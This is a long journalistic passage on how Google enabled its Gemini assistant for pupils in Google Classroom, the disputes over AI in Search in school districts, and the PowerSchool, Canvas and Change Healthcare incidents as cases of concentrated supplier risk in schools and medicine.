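OpenAI and Anthropic had to persuade teachers to open new accounts, but many teachers already used Google's products. *Schools Caught Flat-Footed After Google Makes Gemini Chatbot Available to All Students* (Jiang, 2026) reports that, by Google's count, more than 150 million students and teachers use Google Classroom, its learning management system. Many American pupils also work on Chromebooks, cheap laptops that run Google's software. A district that relies on these products can receive an AI assistant without buying or installing anything. In August 2026, Google's Gemini assistant appeared in Classroom for pupils of every age in many districts. By November, Google was in a public dispute with the country's two largest districts over the AI in its search engine.

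### How Gemini arrived

In early 2025, Google made the Gemini chatbot available by default only to adults. That June, it opened the chatbot to all ages under the terms of Workspace for Education, its suite for schools (*The Gemini app is now available to all education users*, 2025). Google's *New Gemini tools for students and educators* described the chatbot as a "core Workspace service", and the news site Chrome Unboxed reported that every school plan would include it free of charge, so districts didn't need to buy anything new. The school terms bar Google from training its models on what users type.

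Gemini in Classroom is a separate feature that puts the assistant in course pages. It began as a planning aid for teachers, and Google later extended it to university students aged 18 and over. It was on by default for those students, according to Robbie Torney in *What to know about Google turning on Gemini for schools*. Torney heads AI assessments at the Youth AI Safety Institute, part of Common Sense Media, a nonprofit that rates technology for children.

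On 4 August 2026, Google (2026) told administrators that the feature would open to students of all ages, starting on 10 August on the web and a week later on phones. Pupils can now choose an assignment and have Gemini turn the teacher's materials into flashcards or a practice quiz. A "Learn with Gemini" option also appears when they hover over work that is due soon. Some pupils could already use Gemini on its own site, but in Classroom it may already have the instructions for an essay the teacher sets.

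Rogelberg (2026), in *Schools blocking AI from student computers will now lose access*, quotes an internal Google presentation from November 2020 on exposing pupils to the company's products: "You get that loyalty early, and potentially for life." Google replied that the documents mischaracterised its work. The presentation fits Klemperer's account of sellers who compete hardest for customers at the start, though it predates Gemini and doesn't explain the August decision.

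### The administrator's switches

According to Google's *Manage access to Gemini in Classroom*, a pupil sees the Gemini tab only if Gemini in Classroom and at least one of its two underlying services are turned on. Those services are the Gemini app and Gemini Notebook, a tool for studying a chosen set of documents. The pupil's account must also have the role of "Student" in Classroom.

| Gemini in Classroom | Gemini app | Gemini Notebook | What a pupil gets |
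|---|---|---|---|
| On | On | On | The tab, with both sets of tools |
| On | On | Off | The tab, with flashcards, quizzes and "Learn with Gemini" |
| On | Off | On | The tab, with study guides and audio summaries |
| On | Off | Off | No tab |
| Off | On or off | On or off | No tab |

Gemini in Classroom is on by default for all ages, but it stayed off for students in districts that had already turned it off for them. The August change therefore affected districts that had approved one of the underlying services and had not changed the Classroom setting.

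Suppose a district let its high-school pupils use Gemini Notebook for research projects in 2025. Nobody changed the Classroom setting, because it didn't yet apply to children. In August those pupils also got the tab, a homework assistant the district had not agreed to. The district's younger pupils did not get it, because both underlying services were still off for them.

An administrator can exclude only the under-18s by putting their accounts in a separate organisational unit (a set of accounts that share settings) and turning the feature off there. The change can take up to 24 hours. Settings for a configuration group override those for a unit, so the administrator also has to check that no group turns the feature back on for any of those pupils.

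### What other suppliers do by default

Jiang found that Gemini was the only AI chatbot available to K–12 students of all ages. Microsoft's Copilot is off by default for school students, and administrators can turn it on only for those aged 13 or over. OpenAI released a version of ChatGPT for teenagers in August, but it runs on personal accounts, not through districts.

Microsoft is the most useful comparison because it also supplies schools with office software and could have used that position to turn on its assistant. OpenAI's and Anthropic's teacher workspaces have no pupil accounts, so neither company had anything similar to turn on.

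### Notice and control

Google points out that it announced the August change in June and that administrators can turn Gemini off at any time. The company has a good case on control, because it didn't override any district's earlier refusal and doesn't charge for turning Gemini off.

Google has a weaker case that it gave schools enough notice. It announced the change in June, which left them six to ten weeks to prepare, mostly during the summer holidays, and the notice detailing the settings came six days before the launch. Torney reports that several administrators told the *New York Times* they learned of the change only after it happened. Michael Martin, a high-school principal in Ohio, told Jiang he heard about it from a news story. Ohio had just begun requiring every district to have a policy on when teachers and students may use AI.

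Justin Reich, who studies education technology at MIT, said that staff normally have time to weigh a new feature before adopting it. He objected that schools now have to manage change "whenever the tech industry decides we have to deal with it". Torney complained that the rollout "defaults to adoption rather than permission". An administrator can reverse such a default in minutes, but only after learning that it has changed and deciding what the district wants.

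Torney also criticises a search setting. Google is introducing personalised recommendations based on saved activity and location, and they are on by default, even in school accounts for under-18s. Google's *History and Personalization in Search services for Workspace for Education users* gives the example of a pupil whose past science searches shape later explanations. The company doesn't use the saved search history to train generative AI models, and users can turn it off, but districts now have another change to track.

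### The tests of AI in Google Search

Google Search has two AI features. AI Overview puts a generated summary above many search results, and AI Mode is a chatbot in a separate tab. Common Sense Media tested both between 19 May and 1 June 2026 and published its report in July. *Scathing Analysis Concludes Google Search's AI Tools Are Bad for Kids* (Klein, 2026) reports that researchers ran about 2,600 searches with Google's explicit-content filter on, posing as an 11-year-old with a parent-managed account or a 15-year-old without one.

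AI Mode completed all 180 maths problem sets and humanities essays testers gave it. AI Overview missed 29% of explicit statements about suicide and half of the indirect ones, according to *Google's AI search features pose 'unacceptable risk' to children, new report finds* (Grabenstein, 2026). Klein adds that answers to 43% of history questions changed when testers repeated them, and that about a third of the cited sources had no editorial accountability. Common Sense Media gave both features its worst rating, "unacceptable", and advised elementary schools to keep pupils off Google Search.

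Google called the queries narrow, ambiguous and contrived, and said they didn't reflect how people use Search. It couldn't reproduce many of the responses, and its own tests had produced better ones. It also argued that treating an ambiguous query as a mental-health crisis could do harm. Ambiguity is a reasonable objection to some of the safety tests, which depend on judging what an odd remark means. It is a much weaker objection to the homework result, because completing every assignment is not ambiguous behavior.

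The researchers posed as children, so their tests show what AI Mode does when someone asks it to do homework. They don't measure how many pupils ask or how much less they learn. Measuring the effect on learning would require comparing similar classes with and without the feature. Reich told Grabenstein he was confident that far fewer teachers now have pupils search Google, but he hadn't surveyed teachers broadly.

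The testers also used consumer accounts, not school ones, but this probably matters little. The Next Web's *Common Sense Media says Google's AI Search poses an "unacceptable risk"* reports that Google confirmed the AI experience was the same for everyone, and that schools could not remove the AI without blocking Google Search entirely. Amanda Bickerstaff of the organisation AI for Education saw little point in blocking it: "What are you going to say? That kids can't search the web?" Google offers a filter that shows only links, but users can select it only after a search has already produced an AI summary.

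### Google's plan for an off switch

On 3 November 2026, Google announced new controls in *Designing responsible AI for learning* (Phillips, 2026), a post by Chris Phillips, its vice president for education. Gemini, Gemini Notebook, Gemini in Classroom and Search will be "entirely off" for K–12 student accounts until administrators turn them on, as quoted in *Google To Turn Off Google Search For K-12 Schools* (Schwartz, 2026). Google said the change would come early in 2027 and promised schools more details beforehand, but gave no exact date. It also planned a November pilot in selected American schools for a version of Search that takes pupils through homework problems step by step.

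The plan reverses the August default. Google said schools, teachers and policymakers had asked for more control, and called the result "more choice, not less". Administrators will be able to turn on Gemini without Search, or Search without Gemini.

But the setting for Search also covers AI Overview and AI Mode. Phillips told the *New York Times* that "search and A.I. are deeply integrated" and that pupils in schools that ban AI would lose access to Search. Districts that ignored Google's notices in August got an AI tab. Next year everything will be off by default, so a district that ignores the notices will have no Google Search, and one that responds to them still can't choose Search without AI.

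Many people doubt that Google's AI and Search are inseparable. Hundreds of Google employees signed a petition asking the company to let schools turn off the AI and keep Search, according to *As Google threatens to cut schools' search access* (Ortutay, Gecker and Mumphrey, 2026). Alex Bores, a New York state legislator, pointed out that the rival search engine DuckDuckGo lets people choose whether to have AI.

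Google may have reasons unrelated to education for not letting schools turn off AI Overview and keep Search. NPR's *Why is Google cutting off Search from AI-free schools?* (2026) presents a theory from Tracy Pizzo, a former Google employee who worked on education. Online publishers had sued Google under antitrust law, arguing that AI Overview was a separate product from Search, and Pizzo said the judge had dismissed their cases after finding the two integrated. An off switch for schools would be evidence that Google can separate them. Antitrust experts told NPR they weren't entirely convinced but didn't dismiss the idea, and Google didn't answer questions about it. If Pizzo is right, the publishers' lawsuits are affecting what pupils see when they search. Competition authorities have dealt with similar bundles before, notably Microsoft's bundling of Teams with its office software.

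### Whether a district can still refuse

In early September 2026, New York and Los Angeles announced one-year restrictions on pupils' use of generative AI. New York's covers elementary and middle schools, while Los Angeles's covers all pupils on school devices. Both cities had to decide what to do about AI inside products they already used.

Gould (2026) reports in *NYC schools’ standoff with Google over AI raises prospect of no search* that by early November New York had disabled Gemini and AI Mode on the Chromebooks it issues to students. Los Angeles had turned off AI Mode on student devices at the start of the school year. Common Sense Media had said in July that nobody could disable AI Mode, so the districts may have used controls on their own devices, but neither has explained how it turned AI Mode off.

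AI Overview was harder to remove because it appears in the ordinary search results. At first, Los Angeles simply told pupils not to interact with the summaries. Klein (2026), in *AI Is Working Its Way Into Everything*, calls this an imperfect solution because pupils can't easily "unsee" an answer. New York asked Google to turn the feature off, but it was still appearing in early November.

Parents' groups raised the matter at a Los Angeles school board committee on Friday 13 November. By Monday, the district had removed AI Overview from its devices. It called the suspension temporary and didn't say how it had removed the feature, but Ortutay and colleagues think it probably used a third-party tool. Fairfax County in Virginia has reportedly written plug-ins to do the same. TechSpot's *Google says AI can't be separated from Search* (2026) notes that such workarounds depend on how Google structures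 its results pages. They may therefore need repair whenever Google changes those pages, and a small district without programmers would probably have to buy a tool or accept the summaries.

A district can also stop using Google Search. "We can change the default search engine literally overnight," Jack Kelanic, the chief information officer of the Los Angeles district, told the board committee. He is probably right, because a school would have little data to move. Teachers would have to change some lessons and habits, but their assignments and grades would stay where they are.

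Leaving the rest of Google would be much harder. New York has 1.3 million Chromebooks, and its teachers post assignments in Classroom. Kelly Clancy, a parent who campaigns for a total ban on AI in the city's schools, told Gould that disentangling the system from Google would be "incredibly difficult" and that the company was betting on this. Districts can therefore credibly threaten to drop Search, which may be the product Google most wants pupils to get used to, but a threat to abandon Classroom and Chromebooks is much less believable.

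Refusing every kind of generative AI would be harder still. Victor Lee, a professor of education at Stanford, told Klein that the technology now appears in design programs, predictive text and tools that translate or read aloud for pupils. A district that blocked all of it would take useful aids away from children learning English. Lee expects a "ban" will usually mean turning off chatbots and tools that write essays or solve maths problems.

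The restrictions may still have influenced Google. It announced the off-by-default plan two months after the two cities acted, though it credited schools and policymakers in general. Google then angered some of the same districts by refusing to separate Search from AI. Kelly Gonez, a member of the Los Angeles school board, called the November announcement an attempt to "hold school districts hostage", according to *How are schools responding to Google's AI Search controversy?* (Merod, 2026).

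Naveed Hasan, who sits on the New York panel that votes on education contracts, suggested to Gould that the city's contracts bar suppliers from changing software it has already bought unless the city gives permission. Such a clause could have covered both the August change and the dispute over Search. It would need an exception for security fixes, which no school should want to delay, and Google would have to agree to it.

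## The PowerSchool and Canvas breaches

Districts objected to what Google chose to do with its school products, but Google never lost control of them. Two other large suppliers did lose control of theirs. In December 2024, an intruder copied pupils' and teachers' records from PowerSchool, the company behind a widely used student information system. Schools worked normally throughout the breach and learned of it only afterwards. In the spring of 2026, criminals broke into the learning management system Canvas twice in little more than a week, which led to a shutdown in the middle of university finals.

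### How school software consolidated

PowerSchool began with student records and expanded into much of the rest of a district's work, largely through acquisitions. In 2018 it combined with PeopleAdmin, which makes hiring software for schools and colleges. It bought the learning management system Schoology in 2019, the college-planning tool Naviance, used by high-school pupils, in 2021, and the budgeting company Allovue in 2024. The private-equity firm Bain Capital then bought PowerSchool. The sale closed on 1 October 2024, according to Richards (2026), in *Claim your share of the $26.5M PowerSchool securities class action settlement*. According to teiss' *PowerSchool data breach investigation reveals earlier security breach*, the company reaches more than 60 million students and 18,000 institutions worldwide.

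A district that buys several of these products leaves one company holding its data on children, staff and money.

Instructure is known mainly for one product, Canvas. About 41% of higher-education institutions in North America use it, as do many school districts. Canvas alone handles several tasks for a school. TechInformed reports that it has more than 30 million active users and a "multi-tenant" design, meaning that many customers share the same running software. A flaw in that software can expose all of them at once, although Instructure can also repair it for all of them together.

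### One password for many databases

PowerSchool gave each customer a separate database, so breaking into Toronto's records should not have given a thief access to those of the neighbouring Peel district. The weak point was PowerSource, the company's customer support portal, which support staff could use to enter a customer's database for maintenance. Customers could allow this access for a particular repair or leave it "always on".

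The Information and Privacy Commissioner of Ontario's *Privacy Complaint Report* (2025) explains how the intruder used this arrangement. He had the login details of a subcontractor who did technical support from outside the United States. PowerSource didn't require a second proof of identity, such as a code sent to a phone, from PowerSchool's own users, so the password was enough. From the portal he could enter the database of any customer that had left remote maintenance on. An automated script then copied the student table and the educator table from each database.

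CrowdStrike's *Interim Fact Sheet for PowerSchool Group LLC* (2025), from the security firm that investigated, dates the first entry to 19 December 2024 and the last to 28 December. Most of the copying took place on 22 December. The intruder used the maintenance tool and needed no malware. PowerSchool disabled the account on 29 December, about 30 hours after he last used it. PowerSchool learned of the breach when he wrote to demand money, even though CrowdStrike's monitoring software was already running across its systems and a team was watching for threats day and night.

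SecurityWeek, citing CrowdStrike's later findings, reports that somebody had used the same login months earlier, between 16 August and 17 September. PowerSchool kept its logs only briefly, which the Ontario commissioner considers part of the reason it missed the earlier activity.

PowerSchool's written policy required multi-factor authentication, the second proof of identity, on every system that could support it. The company told the commissioner that PowerSource couldn't, because the portal was old and had many dependencies. PowerSchool also had audit reports under two recognised security standards and a summary of a penetration test, in which hired experts try to break in, so a district that asked for paperwork would have received a good deal of it. Burnat and Davidson's model predicts this combination of good paperwork and weak prevention, though the Ontario report doesn't show that lock-in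 caused it here.

The attacker claimed to have records of 62.4 million students and 9.5 million teachers. Canadian regulators have confirmed that the breach affected about 5.2 million people in Canada, 3.86 million of them in Ontario. National Law Review lists Social Security numbers, medical and financial information, disability records and child custody details among the stolen data.

Schools made the theft worse by keeping so much data. In Newfoundland and Labrador, student records went back to 1995, according to *Office of the Information and Privacy Commissioner releases Report P-2026-001* (2026). They included 244,917 health-plan numbers that the education department had no legal authority to collect. The thief could also take the records of people who had left school twenty years earlier and had nothing to gain from the software.

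### A ransom that didn't settle the matter

PowerSchool told its customers about the theft on 7 January 2025, ten days after it received a ransom demand for about $2.85 million in Bitcoin. It paid around that time. The criminals showed the company a video of the data being deleted and promised not to publish it.

In May 2025, the Toronto and Peel districts, among others, received demands for money over the same data. PowerSchool said it had learned that a member of the group had gone rogue. The company had made the first payment on its customers' behalf, but some of them now had to deal with a blackmailer themselves. In a November 2025 report, the Ontario commissioner advised schools to assume that a thief still has the data, whatever the thief promises. At that time, there was no evidence that anyone had published or sold it.

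Matthew Lane, a 19-year-old student in Massachusetts when prosecutors charged him, pleaded guilty in the PowerSchool case and, in October 2025, received a four-year prison sentence. The court also ordered him to pay about $14.1 million in restitution for this crime and the extortion of a telecommunications company (U.S. Attorney's Office, District of Massachusetts, *Worcester College Student Sentenced to Four Years in Prison for Cyber Extortions*, 2025). Prosecutors said he had used stolen login details between August and December 2024, which fits the earlier activity in the logs.

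Pupils, parents and school districts are suing PowerSchool, Bain and the outsourcing company Movate in a federal court in California. According to Bloomberg Government's *Bain Struggles to Dismiss PowerSchool User Data Breach Claims* (2026), the plaintiffs allege that Bain directed PowerSchool to send security work to contractors abroad, and that this required tools that let the contractors bypass districts' consent. On 18 March 2026, the judge allowed most of the claims to proceed, including one that Bain aided and abetted wrongdoing.

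The ruling decides only whether the plaintiffs have described a valid claim, so they still have to prove the facts. Somebody was already misusing the password in August, before Bain's purchase closed, which makes the case against Bain harder. But the mass copying came after the purchase, and a new owner that knew of a weakness could have fixed it.

Two other PowerSchool settlements address different complaints. Richards describes a $26.5 million fund for people who held shares when Bain bought the company. *$17.25M PowerSchool Settlement Resolves Class Action* (2026) describes a settlement over the alleged tracking of students who used Naviance.

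### Two break-ins at Canvas

Instructure has described the Canvas intrusion in written updates and in a webinar for customers. *A Technical Deep Dive Is Not a Crisis Response*, from the education technology newsletter On EdTech, reports the webinar in detail. These accounts and news reports from the time give the following sequence of events.

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 22 April | Attackers send Instructure a support ticket with hidden code in it |
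| 25 April | A support worker opens the ticket and the code runs |
| 28–30 April | Attackers copy data; Instructure notices on the 29th and cuts off their access by the 30th |
| 1 May | Instructure discloses the breach |
| 6 May | Instructure says that Canvas is fully operational and that it believes the incident is contained |
| 7 May | Attackers put a ransom note on about 330 institutions' login pages; Instructure takes Canvas offline |
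| 8–9 May | Instructure restores the service |
| 11 May | Instructure announces an agreement with the attackers |

Both intrusions used cross-site scripting, in which an attacker hides code in something that looks harmless, such as a message or a linked file. The code runs in the browser of whoever opens it, with that person's permissions. The support worker could access customers' data, so for a few days the attackers could too. On 7 May they exploited a second flaw of the same type, in Canvas's discussion feature, and changed the appearance of customers' login pages.

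Instructure's head of security said in the webinar that the second method had let the attackers "sidestep our earlier fix". On EdTech argues that the company probably repaired the one flaw it had found without looking hard enough for similar ones. That seems a fair reading, since the all-clear lasted only a day.

In their ransom note, the attackers told schools to negotiate their own payments whether or not Instructure paid, the security news site Krebs on Security (2026) reported that afternoon. They called themselves ShinyHunters, the name of a group known for stealing and ransoming data. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Between a Breach and a Hard Place* (2026) puts the demand at roughly $10 million.

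Instructure's *Incident Fact Sheet* (2026) says that the company stopped the second attack after about ten minutes and that the attackers took no more data. Instructure then kept Canvas offline while it checked that the attackers no longer had access, so the long outage was its own precaution. The precaution was probably right, but a supplier that runs one shared system has to interrupt thousands of schools to protect the few hundred whose pages show a ransom note. Instructure also told those schools very little. Users who tried to log in saw a notice about "scheduled maintenance".

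### Claims and confirmed facts

Many reports of the breach repeated the attackers' numbers. Instructure has confirmed the types of data but not the scale.

| | Attackers' claim | Instructure's account |
|---|---|---|
| People affected | 275 million | No total in its fact sheet |
| Institutions | Nearly 9,000 | Says it notified those affected; warned that lists in circulation were unverified |
| Messages | Several billion | Some messages taken, number not given |
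| Other personal data | Names, phone numbers, email addresses | Names, usernames, email addresses, student ID numbers, course and enrolment information |
| Coursework and passwords | No specific claim reported | No sign that the attackers took them |

The messages could do the most harm, because a message to a teacher might describe an illness or a family crisis, while an email address is easy to find elsewhere. Federal Student Aid's *Technology Security Alert* (2026), from the US Department of Education, warned that messages could contain identifying information even though that isn't their purpose.

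Instructure hasn't said whether it paid. Instructure's *Security Incident Update & FAQs* (2026) says that under the agreement the attackers returned the data, supplied digital logs of its destruction and promised not to extort any customer. Cybersecurity Dive quotes experts who think this looks like a ransom payment, and some later reports state the payment as fact. Instructure probably did pay, since criminals rarely give up their only leverage for nothing. But there is no more reason to trust the logs than the video PowerSchool received, and Instructure acknowledges in its fact sheet that there is "never complete certainty when dealing with cyber criminals".

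Instructure says the attackers used a free teacher account in both intrusions. These accounts let individual teachers use Canvas without a school contract. According to SC Media's opinion article *The Canvas breach exposed higher ed's third-party identity blind spot*, almost nobody checked who was opening them, and they ran on the same systems as paying customers' accounts. The reported entry route is therefore well supported, but a free account alone didn't give access to 9,000 schools' data. In the first intrusion, it let the attackers get a ticket to an employee who could access that data.

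Federal Student Aid said the incident showed the danger of accounts without multi-factor authentication and urged schools to require it everywhere. That would have been good advice before the PowerSchool theft, which depended on a password. It would probably have done little against the first Canvas intrusion, because the attackers didn't need to steal a teacher's login and the support worker had already signed in. Instructure now makes staff prove their identity again before they enter a customer's account, which addresses that kind of intrusion more directly.

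Reports on the Canvas breach don't mention any arrests for it. *Net Closes Around ShinyHunters with Another FBI Arrest* (Muncaster, 2026) describes several arrests in September and October, but those followed a theft of data from the FBI's jobs site.

### Finals week

The University of Texas at San Antonio postponed finals planned for Friday 8 May, according to On EdTech's *Instructure Is Risking the Trust That Built Canvas*. Other institutions also pushed back exams, and students elsewhere couldn't open assignments. There seems to be no public count of how many exams moved or how many teachers accepted late work, which would have been the easiest solution for a class with an essay due.

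Some of the disruption came from schools' own decisions. The University of Michigan restricted access to Canvas after the 7 May attack while its staff investigated, according to its *Nationwide Canvas Security Incident FAQ*. Other institutions waited days to restore access after Instructure declared the service safe, which is understandable because Instructure had said the same on 6 May, the day before the attack.

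Schools also had to worry about everything they had connected to Canvas. They link outside programs, such as quiz tools and digital textbooks, to their courses through a standard called Learning Tools Interoperability. The older version relies on a secret shared between Canvas and the tool, so it makes sense to replace that secret after a breach. The newer version uses paired public and private keys, which generally don't need replacing. On EdTech found that Instructure's general advice didn't make this distinction clear, so many schools asked tool companies to replace credentials unnecessarily, and those companies spent weeks explaining why they didn't need to. A school with an AI workspace would have to do similar work for its connectors after a breach, so it should keep a list of them in advance.

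Instructure shut down teachers' free Canvas accounts because the attackers had got in through that type of account. The free accounts stayed offline for about three weeks, while paying customers had Canvas back within about two days of the shutdown. Instructure then reopened the free accounts for two days, 28 and 29 May, so that teachers could download their courses and finish the school year.

A teacher who was busy or ill on those two days could have lost access to a year's work until Instructure reopened the service more fully. Teachers with free AI workspaces might fare no better. Their supplier might close free accounts for different technical reasons, but it would have the same commercial reason to restore paying customers first.

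### Why the damage in Britain was small

The best evidence against alarm is a review by the Cyber Monitoring Centre, a British body that rates cyber events from one to five by the damage they do. Computer Weekly's *Canvas breach hit 160 UK unis but caused limited damage* reports the findings. The breach affected about 160 British institutions, but their estimated total losses fell below the £10 million needed for the lowest rating, so the centre didn't formally assess it. That is an average of less than £62,500 per institution. Most of the losses came from response, recovery and managing risk, and little came from interrupted teaching.

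CIR Magazine's *Canvas cyber incident prompts HE resilience warning* reports that teachers who couldn't use Canvas moved to other platforms, worked from course materials they had saved locally, and taught in person. A lecturer with slides on a laptop and students in the room can teach without Canvas for a day.

Britain was also lucky with the time of day. The University of Manchester says the outage happened on the evening of 7 May, when few people were teaching. In the United States it began during the working day, in exam season. The British figure is therefore a good guide to the cost of a short outage with some warning, but it probably understates what American universities lost. It also doesn't account for the long-term risk to people whose data was stolen, who may receive more convincing scam emails for years.

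The Cyber Monitoring Centre credits human teaching for "resilience that may not exist in more automated sectors". When Canvas fails, teachers still know the lesson and can mark the essays. A department that had left planning and marking to an AI workspace for several years would find that harder, though most teachers could manage for now.

### Preparing for a lost day

The same review recommends that institutions rehearse breaches and outages and, where possible, keep the data layer separate from the program people use. A university may then be able to recover and check its grades even if it can't trust the program. But Instructure decides how Canvas is built, so most customers can only ask for this separation when they negotiate.

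Teachers can download the gradebook every week and keep exam papers and a class contact list outside Canvas, all without Instructure's help. A department can decide in advance who may postpone an exam and how it will tell students. These measures take minutes and would have covered most of what a university needed on 8 May.

Local copies carry a privacy risk, because a gradebook on a teacher's laptop is another copy for somebody to steal. The PowerSchool theft was so damaging partly because schools had kept old records. The sensible compromise is to copy only what the next few weeks require, leaving out records such as medical histories, then protect the copy and delete it at the end of term.

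On EdTech mainly criticizes Instructure's response for ignoring the disruption to coursework. The company's architect and security staff spoke for about 25 minutes in a webinar without mentioning missed assignments or postponed finals. The newsletter suspects that lawyers advised silence because lawsuits were likely. A school that wants a supplier's help with continuity would therefore be wise to put it in the contract, before a crisis makes lawsuits likely.

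### Why schools stayed with Canvas

There is no public count of institutions that have left Canvas since May, but there was no sign of a large departure by the autumn. American universities had about fifteen weeks between the outage and the start of the new academic year, which alone would have made a large departure difficult. In that time, a university that wanted to leave would have had to choose a replacement, sign a contract, move thousands of courses, reconnect its tools and train its staff, many of whom are away in the summer.

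Michael Klein, senior director for preparedness and response at the Institute for Security and Technology, convened state officials during the crisis. In an interview with the institute, he said the decision to reconnect to Canvas depended on how badly schools needed it for students to graduate, whether it was linked to other sensitive systems, and whether schools could do their own risk assessment. Large institutions often could, while small ones often had to rely on Instructure's assurances.

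Switching costs evidently played a part in universities' decisions to stay with Canvas, but staying doesn't prove they were locked in. The service came back quickly, leaving would not have recovered the stolen messages, and a rival learning management system might have had similar flaws. A university could reasonably conclude that a supplier that had just been publicly embarrassed by a breach, and had hired outside experts, would be safer the next year than one that had not yet had a serious breach.

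Dipan Mann, who runs the security firm Cloudskope, told Krebs on Security that customers could either pressure Instructure or absorb the breach quietly, and that schools have usually done the second. Some customers did organise. Internet2's *Ongoing Instructure Security Incident and NET+ Support* describes a meeting on 12 May at which more than 235 people questioned Instructure's representatives. Internet2, which negotiates contracts for universities, also gave its subscribers a summary of the forensic findings and a copy of the contract, under which they have rights of their own. These steps gave subscribers some influence over Instructure without requiring any of them to leave it.

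### Who could coordinate the response

Nobody had authority over the whole American response. Instructure controlled Canvas, and each school or state decided whether to connect to it. Some states could disconnect all their schools with one decision, while others didn't know which of their districts used Canvas. Michael Klein recalled joining a call where officials were deciding whether to disconnect an entire state.

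He handled the PowerSchool breach from inside the Department of Education, where he brought together 41 states and Guam through a council he had helped set up. By the time of the Canvas breach, the government had dismantled that council, and the Department of Homeland Security had suspended a wider framework for talks between federal agencies and companies. Working from a nonprofit, he gathered 22 states on 8 May and 24 on 11 May. He said he felt like "one person holding together a sector" and relied on people who already knew him.

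His account comes from his employer, which wants the government to restore these bodies. The federal government did respond. The Department of Education spoke to Instructure's head of security, collected reports from schools, published advice and asked the company for information under the student-privacy law FERPA. None of this gave the department the power to say when Canvas was safe. Homeland Security started a replacement framework, Anchor CI, a couple of months later.

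Australia had a clearer arrangement. Western Sydney University's *Canvas cyber incident* refers to a national response coordinated by a government office. The university didn't get full information any faster, because it was still waiting for Instructure to say exactly what data the attackers had taken. A coordinator can spare thousands of schools from asking the same questions, but the supplier still has to answer them, and a coordinating role doesn't in itself include the power to compel a critical supplier.

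### What consolidation contributed

Weak security was the immediate cause of both breaches. PowerSchool let one password open a support portal with access to many districts, and Instructure let code in a support ticket run with an employee's permissions. A company of any size could have made or avoided these mistakes.

Consolidation determined how far the harm spread. If a thousand districts had used a thousand unconnected suppliers, each with PowerSchool's weaknesses, an attacker would have needed a thousand passwords. The number of customers widened the PowerSchool breach more than the number of products did. The thief copied tables from the student information system, and the available findings don't mention theft from the company's hiring, budgeting or college-planning products. A district that bought only the student information system would therefore have suffered much the same loss.

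The Canvas shutdown interrupted assignments, exams, grades and class messages all at once because teachers kept them in one program. A university with separate exam software could have continued its exams, though perhaps not if students had to reach that software through Canvas.

Size also makes a supplier worth attacking. The $2.85 million ransom demanded from PowerSchool comes to less than $160 for each of its 18,000 institutions. Few criminals would blackmail a single school for that amount, but the total is worth the effort. The Institute for Security and Technology puts the Canvas demand at $10 million and the number of institutions at 8,809, which comes to about $1,100 each. Rich institutions are worth attacking individually, though. ShinyHunters had earlier demanded $1 million from the University of Pennsylvania.

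There is also some evidence that consolidation made security worse by making the platforms harder to repair. PowerSource was hard to modernise partly because so much depended on it. Instructure has been slow to extend a protective filter across Canvas because some of the filter's rules break the outside tools that schools rely on.

Customers had too little bargaining power with PowerSchool. Most of the Ontario institutions told the commissioner that PowerSchool was hesitant to give them information, even when their regulator asked for it. The Office of the Information and Privacy Commissioner of Alberta's *Ontario and Alberta privacy commissioners release investigation findings into PowerSchool breach* (2025) calls on governments to strengthen schools' bargaining position through public purchasing. But better contracts would help only if somebody enforced them. The Newfoundland and Labrador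 commissioner found some weak contract wording, but concluded that the main problem was PowerSchool's failure to do what it had promised.

Smaller systems aren't necessarily safer. The FBI's jobs site was a separate system run by an outside company, and Muncaster reports that the attackers got in through a flaw a contractor had allegedly failed to patch. If a thousand districts ran their own databases, many would patch late and have no money for monitoring.

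In both breaches, the attacker reached customers' data through someone whose job was to help those customers. This is the closest parallel to the risk in an AI workspace. A district choosing a workspace should ask which of the supplier's employees and contractors can open its data, whether the district must approve access each time, and whether free accounts run on the same systems as its own.

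## The Change Healthcare outage

In February 2024, criminals attacked Change Healthcare, a clearinghouse that passes insurance claims and payments between American doctors and insurers. Doctors waited much longer than Canvas's paying customers, who had service back within about two days, and for weeks many practices took in far less money than usual. No AI was involved, but this is the best-documented case of a profession losing a company its work depended on. The evidence includes surveys of doctors and hospitals and a study of government payment data.

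### One claim, there and back

Suppose a patient sees a family doctor. Before the visit, the practice uses its software to check with the insurer, through the clearinghouse, that the patient's insurance is valid. After the visit, the practice sends the clearinghouse a claim listing the diagnosis, the treatment and the charge. The clearinghouse checks the claim for errors and forwards it to the insurer, whose software applies rules, called edits, to catch duplicates and treatments the policy doesn't cover. If the claim passes, the insurer pays and returns an electronic remittance advice, a notice of what it paid and why. The practice needs that notice to bill the patient for the rest.

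A clearinghouse saves the practice from building a separate link to every insurer. Judge Carl Nichols's 2022 ruling on UnitedHealth's purchase of Change, *United States of America et al v. UnitedHealth Group Incorporated et al*, describes how clearinghouses connect doctors and insurers. A doctor and an insurer can exchange a claim only if both connect to the same clearinghouse, directly or through a go-between. No clearinghouse connects directly to every doctor and insurer, so clearinghouses pass claims to one another. Some insurers take all their claims through a "gateway", a single entry point run by one company. In 2021, doctors and hospitals submitted 97% of medical claims electronically, and 95% of them used clearinghouses.

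Change ran the largest clearinghouse. Just over half of all commercial medical claims passed through it, according to the ruling. The Office of Financial Research (2024), part of the US Treasury, puts the value at $2 trillion a year, or 44% of the money expected to flow through American medicine in 2024. The same brief also uses about $375 billion a quarter, or $1.5 trillion a year, so the dollar figures are rough. In *Testimony of Andrew Witty*, UnitedHealth's chief executive told the Senate that Change processed about 6% of all payments (Witty, 2024). That much smaller figure covers only the payment service. An insurer could receive a claim through Change and pay the doctor by another route.

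Change had also added products until many customers could get all the services they needed from it. About 189,000 medical providers used its software and services, which included pharmacy claims and insurers' advance approval of treatment. Some customers didn't know they depended on it. *Physician Practices Bear the Cost of the Change Healthcare Ransomware Attack* (Targeted Therapies in Oncology, 2024) gives an oncology practice's account of the first day. The practice's scheduling program, athenaOne, stopped working, and the staff learned only later that the cause was an attack on Change.

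### The merger the government couldn't stop

UnitedHealth Group owns UnitedHealthcare, the country's largest commercial health insurer, and Optum, a health services business. In January 2021 it agreed to buy Change for about $13 billion and combine it with Optum. The Justice Department, New York and Minnesota sued to block the deal in February 2022.

They made three main arguments. The first was that Optum and Change were the two dominant sellers of software that applies edits to claims. Change's product, ClaimsXten, had nearly 70% of that market. The second was that UnitedHealth would use rival insurers' claims data, which flowed through Change, to help its own insurance business. The third was that it would withhold clearinghouse improvements from those rivals.

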